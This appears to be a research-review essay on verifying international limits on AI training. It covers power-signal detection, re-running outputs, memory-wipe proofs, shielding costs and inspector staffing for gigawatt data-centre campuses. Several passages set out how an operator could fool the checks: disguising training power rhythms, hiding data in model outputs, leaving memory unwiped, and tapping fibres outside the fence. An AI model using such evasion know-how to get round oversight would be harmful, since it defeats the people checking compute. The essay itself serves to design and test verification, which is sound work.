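In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what an outside meter would record and presents software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. With at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

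They tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid much of the training. The software missed the most effective version in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, it caught 87 percent of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. Running this test for longer would probably not have caught most of the disguised runs it missed on the first day. In a small training experiment, this disguise needed 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model, which would stretch the 30-day run to 58 days.

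The biggest weakness is that all the power data was simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training data on published measurements but had to construct the inference data. Some legitimate work, such as answering a large batch of stored questions, also draws power rhythmically, and permitted fine-tuning would set off the alarm too. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm. Operators might install them just to protect the electricity grid, so the verifier would need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

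Heat is less useful for recognising training because coolant warms and cools too slowly to follow a one-second cycle. Its temperature mainly helps to confirm the total energy used.

### How much work fits into the energy

Even a perfect energy meter can't count operations, because the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the number format. The same meter reading could therefore result from very different numbers of operations.

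They derived the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record can't rule out. In slightly simplified notation, it is the smaller of two limits:

*β = min [ (h × (r₁ − r₀) + e) / c , (1 − h) × s ]*

Here *β* is the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, and *h* is the share that the declared work takes up. The declared work uses between *r₀* and *r₁* units of energy per operation, *e* is the uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Hidden work may run *s* times as fast as declared work if it uses a simpler number format. Energy sets one limit on the hidden work, and the time left free on the chip sets the other.

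For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the measured values are *r₀* = 1.10, *r₁* = 2.19, *e* = 0.13 and *c* = 0.51, and the speed ratio *s* is 2. If the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, both limits are about 1.16, so a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity.

This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41 percent. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions in the study, the upper limit falls to 5.9 percent. If the same percentage applied to the 100,000-chip hall, the hall could still perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in 30 days, 15 times the draft treaty's limit.

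### Traffic inside and outside the hall

The links between racks carry more direct evidence than the power supply does, because large training runs regularly send gradients across them. Cankaya and colleagues note that taps on these internal links could capture the numbers used in the computation. Tapping only the outside links makes it harder to get hidden results out but doesn't directly prevent the hidden work.

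A verifier watching outside traffic could still become suspicious if a hall ran at full power for a month and sent out very few answers. But some models do a great deal of computation before giving a short reply, so the ratio of text to energy would vary a lot between halls with honest operators. An operator could also send out meaningless text to make the hall look busy, so the verifier would have to check whether the declared model had produced it.

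### Re-running the declared answers

Re-execution can link an answer to a particular model, but even an honest answer may not match exactly because of rounding errors. *DiFR* (2025) therefore treats the comparison as a statistical test. The verifier measures how far the declared model's predictions differ from the recorded text, then judges whether the difference comes from rounding errors or from the operator using a different model or settings.

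The method that Rinberg and colleagues tested limits an operator to hiding data in less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. For a rack that sends out 20 kilobytes of text a second, half a percent is 8.6 megabytes a day, or about 1.4 million words. Moving a large model at that rate would be very slow, but the operator could easily receive a hidden model's answers.

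Matching outputs may not be enough to show that the operator did the declared work. Baker and colleagues require a declaration to be faithful, meaning that running the declared work gives the recorded result, and unique, meaning that the operator could not practically have faked the declaration without doing that work. For training, the verifier must also rule out a false history pieced together from different runs.

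According to Scher and Thiergart, a verifier could check practically all the properties of a declared training run, including its data, by re-running part of it. The operator would have to give the complete record of the run to a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, for comparison with that record. They rate these snapshots as moderately feasible and expect them to take one to five years to develop.

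However, these methods check only declared work. A correct answer may take a chip only a fraction of a second, and it doesn't show what the chip did for the rest of the day.

### Accounting for the chips' time and memory

To find hidden work, the verifier can compare the declared work with everything the hall could have done. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls this proof of work or proof of memory, and the essay describes three steps:

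1. The verifier re-runs a sample of outputs to confirm that the declared model produced them.
2. It measures how much chip time and memory this work needs, and scales the result up to all the declared work.
3. It compares the total with the capacity of the servers.

In one day, 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours. If the verifier estimates that the day's answers needed 2.2 million, about 8 percent of the hall's time is unexplained. Some of that time could have an innocent explanation, because servers break down and customers ask fewer questions at night, but the operator would need to prove that the chips were idle.

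Proof of memory applies the same test to storage. The approved model and the data it is working on should take up nearly all the memory in use. The operator can fill the remaining space with random-looking numbers and show the verifier that they are still there. That leaves no room for a second model, even if the chips have enough spare computing time to run one.

### How to prove that a memory is empty

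Memory wipes use the same idea to remove hidden progress. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends the operator a short seed. The operator's hardware uses the seed to generate enough numbers to overwrite its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a deadline too short for the hardware to recalculate them. If the correct numbers arrive on time, they must have been in memory, so the old contents are gone.

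The numbers are hard to recalculate because each one depends on earlier ones:

*L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))*

*L(n)* is the number stored at location *n*, *H* is a hash function, and *p₁* to *pₖ* are the earlier locations whose numbers are used to calculate *L(n)*. Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a server processor. At that speed, a cheater can calculate 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline. The test therefore uses only numbers that take at least 65,536 hashes to reconstruct.

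The operator has to wipe everything at the same time, or it could move a hidden model from one device to another. The software that performs the wipe also needs a small part of the memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that no more than about 0.005 percent of a rack's memory can be left over, which is about 1 gigabyte on a rack of 100 recent chips. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 0.005 percent of the locations held something else, the verifier would need to check about 60,000 of them, which would take a minute at one millisecond each.

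Filling the memory takes much longer. Amodo Design tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and on hardware with H200 chips. From the H200 results, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the tray's disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, the wipe could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to about 160 megabytes a second after the first few gigabytes. Keeping the disks outside the racks might solve this, but the verifier would then have to monitor them separately.

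Amodo Design expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped. If that much remained on each of the 18 trays in a GB200 rack, the total could be up to 18 gigabytes, which is enough for a small model. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole rack.

### What would slow training substantially

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates how well each check would have to work, after about a week of research. Any one of these thresholds would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

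| Check | Threshold | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computation | More than 95% | About 94% under the tightest restrictions, from A100 measurements |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for each wipe, without disks |
| Re-running outputs | Less than 0.01% of output free for hidden data | Less than 0.5% |

Training can be divided between declared halls and hidden sites, so a declared hall must have very little capacity left for secret work. The 95 percent threshold is based on the assumption that a government might have about 5 percent of its chips in secret data centres anyway. Wipes have to happen every few minutes so that the operator doesn't have time to restore its progress over the capped link between them. The limit for re-execution is 50 times stricter than the best result because an operator might need to get out only a small, carefully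 chosen part of the hidden work.

The comparison with 94 percent is only rough, since Kimpson and colleagues counted operations against the chip's maximum speed. The time needed for wipes is a more obvious problem. If each wipe took 43 minutes, a hall that wiped every few minutes would do almost nothing else. Wiping once a day would take about 3 percent of the hall's time, but it would give the operator hours to restore its progress.

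When the essay first appeared, the author knew of no prototype that reached any of the thresholds and was unsure whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. In a later note, after further thought and conversations, the author thought it feasible to develop them at short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months. Proof of memory and re-execution seemed the most workable. This is one person's judgement, but AI developers are already working on exact re-execution for their own reasons.

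The thresholds are meant to slow frontier training and would not enforce every rule. Five percent of the 100,000-chip hall could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days. 0.01 percent of a rack's text is still 29,000 words a day, enough for an operator who only wants a hidden model to answer a few questions. The checks also depend on training needing much more communication than inference. According to the essay, better algorithms could change that, especially if AI systems do the research.

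### What the operator would have to reveal

By Kimpson and colleagues' figures, a verifier with only a power meter learns very little about the model but can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of declared capacity. Reducing that to 5.9 percent requires re-running the operator's work, which means bringing its model, code and customers' questions into the isolated room.

Power measurements can expose secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. An operator might reasonably refuse a probe that takes 10 million readings a second if the verifier could take the recordings home. The recordings could instead stay in the building, and only the classifier's result would leave. A meter that takes two readings a second would reveal much less, and in the simulation it was fast enough to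 detect ordinary training.

Memory wipes are the easiest check to reconcile with secrecy, because the verifier sees only numbers generated from its own seed, but they take computing time away from the operator. A building meter, memory wipes and limits on the links might provide enough evidence to verify a simple ban on training without anyone reading the operator's code. If the agreement allows only approved models, the verifier has to check which model gave the answers, which is hard to do without re-execution or a mathematical proof.

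### A blind test on 1,000 chips

Researchers need real power data from many chips working together before they can settle whether a verifier can tell training from inference. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record such data but lack the hardware. A useful test would need about 1,000 chips. These would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price for H100s, so a developer or government would probably have to lend them.

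The test could run for 120 days. On 60 of them, chosen at random, a red team would train a model while pretending to serve customers. On the other 60, the chips would do only permitted work, including fine-tuning and large batches of stored questions. The red team should have a copy of the detector and several months to prepare. It should also try reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This training is mostly inference, so it may be the hardest kind to recognise.

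Sensors would simultaneously record the power drawn by the building, the racks and individual chips, along with the traffic between racks. Inspectors would judge whether training took place each day, first from the building meter alone and then again as each other source was added. If they recognised 57 of the 60 training days, the true detection rate would probably be between 86 and 99 percent. The organisers would also have to test the red team's models, because disguised training is no threat if the disguise prevents the model from learning.

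Sixty honest days without a false alarm would still be consistent with a rate of one every 20 days. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 days would take about 300 such days, which the organisers could collect by running several groups of chips in parallel.

If the building meter were enough to enforce a training ban, governments would not need to put instruments on the operator's servers. If sensors worked only on individual chips, every monitored hall would need far more equipment, and operators would have to accept probes that might reveal their models. If the red team could evade all the sensors while training at nearly full speed, a ban would have to rely on re-execution, memory wipes or switching the chips off.

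## Can it be done on a gigawatt campus?

A method that works on 1,000 chips might be too slow or need too many people on a site with 400,000. The largest AI campuses now have many halls, often with builders at work next door. The evidence on whether such a campus could be sealed consists of satellite estimates, company statements, design studies and arithmetic.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

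The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI sites using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It measures them by IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. About 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

The campus with the most power is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that 18 buildings are running and 14 more will follow in 2028. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI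 and also serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 946 MW | 824 MW |
| Computing power, in H100s | 818,000 | 1.11 million | 1.02 million |
| Actual chips (rough estimate) | 1.4 million | 440,000 | 400,000 |
| Floor area | Over 330,000 m² | About 93,000 m² in the main building | About 370,000 m² |
| Work under way | 14 more buildings | A third building | Two buildings next door for Microsoft |

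New Carlisle has the most chips but the least computing power, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are slower than Nvidia's newest. Its floor area is based on a DataCenterNews report that each building exceeds 200,000 square feet. The floor area for Colossus 2 covers only the main building and comes from Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The total for Abilene comes from Crusoe (2025), the company that built it.

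Fewer people work in these halls than build them. Amazon had hired nearly 1,000 people at New Carlisle by June 2026, according to Inside INdiana Business' *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires*. Crusoe counted 7,000 electricians and other tradespeople arriving at Abilene every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

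In March 2026, Crusoe (2026) announced two more buildings and a power plant beside the existing Abilene campus, which would bring the whole site to 2.1 gigawatts. Crusoe had already started clearing the land and expected to power up the first of the new buildings in mid-2027.

### Secure government buildings

A room accredited to hold US secrets can be as small as a single office. Agencies rarely publish what such rooms cost or how long they took to accredit, so the best public comparisons are a few very large buildings.

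The headquarters of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in Virginia has about 214,000 square metres of floor and cost about $1.7 billion, or $7,900 per square metre. It took roughly four years to build and opened in 2011. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah cost at least $1.5 billion and has a power supply of 65 megawatts. Its computer halls cover about 9,300 square metres, within a complex at least ten times that size. Electrical failures delayed its opening.

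An ordinary AI building does not cost much less per square metre. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists one Abilene building at 484,960 square feet and $292 million, or about $6,500 per square metre. Epoch AI estimates that a complete Abilene building, including its chips, costs $3.9 billion. Even if security doubled the construction cost, it would add about 7.5 percent to the total.

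Time is a bigger problem. The filing allows a year to construct the building, and Crusoe says it powered up the first two Abilene buildings in under a year. For the government buildings, the builder and occupant were on the same side, so those projects don't show how quickly inspectors could clear a building whose owner they suspect.

### RAND's design and its limits

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for new facilities that would protect a trained model from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes on some links. Engineers would include only the features the facility needs and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components and the rules by which the separated parts communicate. RAND says operators could build such a facility now with proven technology, but recommends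 detailed design and prototyping first.

The facility would have little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the facility's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers and often changes its software would probably find the constraints unacceptable across a whole campus.

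The same constraints would make a treaty inspector's job easier. If the software never changes, a recording of honest work stays valid longer. Less outside traffic means less data for the operator to explain, and fewer visitors mean fewer searches.

However, RAND's design protects the operator from outsiders, while a treaty also has to protect the verifier from the operator. An operator could follow the design exactly and still run a banned model behind its defences. The design also covers only inference, so it offers no template for a hall used for training. Its most realistic use on a gigawatt campus might be a small, specially built hall for the most sensitive work.

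### What grows with the size of the site

Checking a building's structure takes more work as its floor area grows. Suppose each laser scan takes five minutes and covers 50 square metres between the racks. Scanning 370,000 square metres would take about 620 hours, so eight teams could finish in two weeks. Comparing the scans with the drawings and checking under the floors would take longer, but the job is still manageable if the building doesn't change afterwards.

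As a site gets larger, its perimeter grows more slowly than its area. DataCenterNews reports that the New Carlisle site covers 1,200 acres, or nearly 5 square kilometres. If the site were square, its fence would be 8.8 kilometres long, less than twice the perimeter at Votkinsk. The fence would need about 176 cameras at START's maximum spacing of 50 metres.

The number of network taps depends on how much data leaves the campus, which can be very little. At the rate per chip that Cankaya took from DeepSeek's servers, a campus of 400,000 chips would send out about 1.2 terabits a second, which a dozen or so 100-gigabit links could carry. If the operator stripped the labels from the text, the total would fall to about 19 gigabits a second, which would fit on one link. A few well-guarded rooms at the edge of the campus could therefore hold all the taps on the outside links.

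The work of searches, escorts and supervised repairs grows with the number of people and machines. If 1,000 employees were each searched on entering and leaving once a day, and each search took two minutes, inspectors would spend about 67 hours a day on searches. Repairs are harder to centralise than searches because an inspector has to go to the rack.

Random sampling also gets harder. Sixty checks were enough to find a theft of about 5 percent from a hall of 8,192 chips. On a campus of 400,000, 5 percent is 20,000 chips, but a cheater would need only about 156 of the newer chips to match the 390 H100s that could finish a banned run within a month. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a theft that small, inspectors would have to check about 7,700 chips. At five minutes each, this would take 20 inspectors four days.

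Percentage tolerances cause a similar problem. A meter accurate to 1 percent could be wrong by 8.2 megawatts at Abilene, enough to run about 6,900 H100s, which could finish a banned run in less than two days. An operator allowed to leave 5 percent of the campus's computing unexplained could finish one in under six hours. Separate meters on each building and row of racks would help, but the verifier would still need a limit on the total.

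### Shielding at $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks

In May 2026, MIRI estimated that the parts for its retrofitted shielding would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each unit of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The steel for one enclosure costs a few hundred dollars. Much of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, because manufacturers make most of them by hand to order, and MIRI had to guess what mass production would cost.

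Abilene would need about 700 such units if all its racks held 72 chips. The parts would then cost between $24 million and $105 million, a small amount for a campus that Epoch AI values at $31.2 billion.

The estimate leaves out guards, inspections, destroyed samples and downtime, which could easily cost more than the parts. Dismantling ten racks would cost $40 million each time, by MIRI's figures. If installing the shielding took every rack out of use for a week, the lost time would be worth about $120 million, assuming the operator spreads the cost of the campus evenly over five years.

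Training could also raise the price. MIRI proposes that the verifier regenerate the light in every fibre at the boundary, which would take only a handful of devices for an inference pod but hundreds for a training pod. MIRI estimates the cost for training at a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. One percent would be $320,000 per unit, more than twice the top of the range for the shielding.

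MIRI designed its example for liquid-cooled Nvidia racks, whereas Epoch AI believes New Carlisle uses direct air cooling. If the air warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, removing 1,037 megawatts of heat would take about 86,000 cubic metres of air a second. At a speed of 3 metres a second, each of the 18 buildings would need about 1,600 square metres of openings for incoming air and the same area for outgoing air. Fitting security grilles to openings this large is possible, but forcing the air through shielded bends might require bigger fans or a different cooling system.

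### How many inspectors one campus would need

The number of inspectors per site varies widely between inspection regimes. The IAEA has about one inspector for every five facilities. If each of Abilene's eight buildings counted as a facility, this ratio would give the campus about two inspectors. The INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at a single missile plant, because they watched the gates around the clock.

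The following estimate assumes that each Abilene building needs its own strict gate, with a team as large as the one at Votkinsk. It also assumes 80 supervised repairs a day, based on the repair rate used earlier for a hall of 100,000 chips.

| Task | Basis for the estimate | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 30 people for each of eight buildings | 240 |
| Repairs | Two inspectors for an hour and a half per repair | 52 |
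| Chip counts | 7,700 chips every three months, five minutes each | 2 |
| Cameras, seals and taps | Assumed | 20 |
| Total | | 314 |

One campus would therefore need more people than the IAEA's core group of 275 inspectors. If the whole campus shared one Votkinsk-sized gate, the total would fall to 104 people. But the gate team would have only four people on duty around the clock, or 96 hours of work a day, and searching 1,000 employees on the way in and out would use 67 of those hours. A shared gate would also let people move freely between buildings. An agreement that only kept chips in place would probably need only remote cameras and regular counts, which take 22 people in this estimate.

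Recruiting the inspectors could be much harder than paying them. Paying 314 inspectors $130,000 each would cost $41 million a year, equal to 0.13 percent of the campus's estimated price. By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Those data centres would need about 5,800 inspectors at Abilene's ratio of inspectors to power.

These figures do not include construction, which could need the most people. At the Soviet embassy in Washington, about 30 people watched 100 builders. At that ratio, Abilene's 7,000 tradespeople would require about 2,100 supervisors. The looser ratio the Americans used in Moscow, which failed, would require 175 to 350. An agreement could reduce the burden by banning new construction inside the monitored perimeter, or by treating each new building as outside the perimeter until inspectors had cleared it.

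### One training run in several buildings

Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. This is convenient for estimating power, but a verifier needs to know which buildings can be used together to train a model.

A boundary could go around a rack, a group of racks, a building or the whole campus. For Abilene, the size of the enclosure makes an enormous difference to what the chips inside could do. These times use MIRI's assumed speeds and treat every rack as holding 72 chips:

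| Boundary | Number at Abilene | Chips inside each | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations inside one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | About 5,600 | 72 | 64 days |
| Eight racks | About 700 | 576 | 8 days |
| Building | 8 | 50,000 | 2.2 hours |
| Campus | 1 | 400,000 | 17 minutes |

Cutting the links between buildings would therefore do almost nothing to enforce the draft treaty's limit, but it would do more to slow the largest training runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimated record when the draft appeared, would take about six days on the whole campus and about six and a half weeks in a single building.

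Smaller boundaries restrict the chips more, but they also interfere with permitted work. Operators often use one pod to process customers' questions and another to generate the answers, with a fast link between them, to use the hardware efficiently. MIRI therefore treats two pods as the smallest practical unit for inference, although an operator could fit both functions into less hardware. MIRI also warns that slow links don't fully prevent joint training, because a cheater could send much less data between pods by accepting a moderately worse model.

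If the agreement permits training across several buildings, a verifier has to check the traffic between them. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests treating each cluster as an island and requiring the operator to explain everything that enters or leaves it. Recording all this traffic would be expensive, so the verifier would tap every fibre but record only a few at a time, chosen at random so that the operator could not predict which.

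Suppose 10,000 fibres joined two buildings and the verifier could record 100 of them at a time, switching to a new random set every minute. If a hidden training run used 100 of the fibres continuously, the verifier would have about a 63 percent chance of recording some of it in the first minute, and over 99 percent within five. But if the operator used one fibre for one minute to copy a finished model into another building, the verifier would have only a 1 percent chance of recording it.

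The operator could also copy data from a cable that runs outside the fence. According to Cleanview, the Colossus sites occupy four properties on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi border, one of them a power plant. Baxtel's *xAI*, a page in a trade directory, reports plans for two more sites in Mississippi with 420,000 additional chips. If a data cable crossed open ground between two sites, the operator could divert some of its light and copy everything sent over the cable. The data would still arrive unchanged, so the hashes at both ends would match. A verifier should therefore treat anything sent over such a cable as having left the halls, unless inspectors also guard the route.

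Several companies may also share a campus. At Colossus 2, re-running a sample of the work could require models and code from three competitors. SpaceXAI could let inspectors into the site but might not be able to give them Anthropic's model. Each customer would need to accept the monitoring before its work entered the hall.

### A few huge sites or many small ones

The method may not work at this scale. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Abilene's computing power grew eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If inspectors took two years to install a system designed for today's largest site, the record would grow about elevenfold in that time if the trend continued. But the trend may pause first, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will be meaningfully larger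 than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

The opposite argument is that inspectors would rather guard a few huge sites than search for many small ones. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene together have as much computing power as 2.9 million H100s. If Amazon divided New Carlisle's computing power into clusters equal to 5,000 H100s each, there would be 164 clusters. A team of 30 at each cluster would require about 4,900 inspectors, compared with 540 for a team of 30 at each of New Carlisle's 18 buildings.

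Large sites are also much harder to hide. Epoch AI has found and measured them without entering them, but warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A 6-megawatt cluster is far below that size. Satellite images still leave plenty of doubt about what the buildings contain and when they were built or began running. Epoch AI often infers that a building is running from how long ago its roof was finished. On its New Carlisle page, it reports that foundations for the new buildings were visible in May 2026, but describes the same land as bare on 3 June.

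The second argument seems stronger for finding and guarding chips, since fences, taps and specialist equipment cost less per chip on a large site. It is weaker for checking what the chips compute, because even a tolerable percentage of error at Abilene is large enough to hide a whole banned training run. A government that wanted to use large campuses would probably have to divide them, with separate meters, taps and records for each building or pod.

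Concentration would also give a government more reason to fear that a rival's inspectors were choosing targets. And inspectors could guard the largest campuses perfectly and still miss most of the chips, because many are already elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large US sites held only about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025.

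### Figures that operators could supply now

Any large operator could improve the staffing estimate with a month of gate records showing how many people and vehicles passed each door and how many fibres crossed each building's walls. A gate team of 30 would be more than a 50,000-chip building needed if it had 100 employees and received only five trucks a day, but might be too few if thousands of contractors used the same entrance.

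A trial should start with one building and later add a second. If the first needed 40 inspectors and the second only ten more, a gigawatt campus would look manageable. If the second also needed 40, adding buildings would not have reduced the number of inspectors per building. The organisers should secretly remove or add 156 chips in each phase, because a cheater cares more about the number of chips than about their share of the campus.

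The organisers should also measure how long it takes to inspect a new building before the racks arrive. A $3.9 billion building costs about $2.1 million a day when its price is spread over five years. If the building sat idle during the inspection, a two-week inspection would cost the operator $30 million and a three-month one nearly $200 million. An operator might accept a two-week delay if it could plan for it, but would have a strong reason to resist a three-month one.

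Finally, governments need a census of where the chips are. If 90 percent were in 100 large sites, inspectors could concentrate on those and use sales records and intelligence to look for the rest. If half were in thousands of small server rooms, governments would have to move the chips or rely much more on controls built into them.
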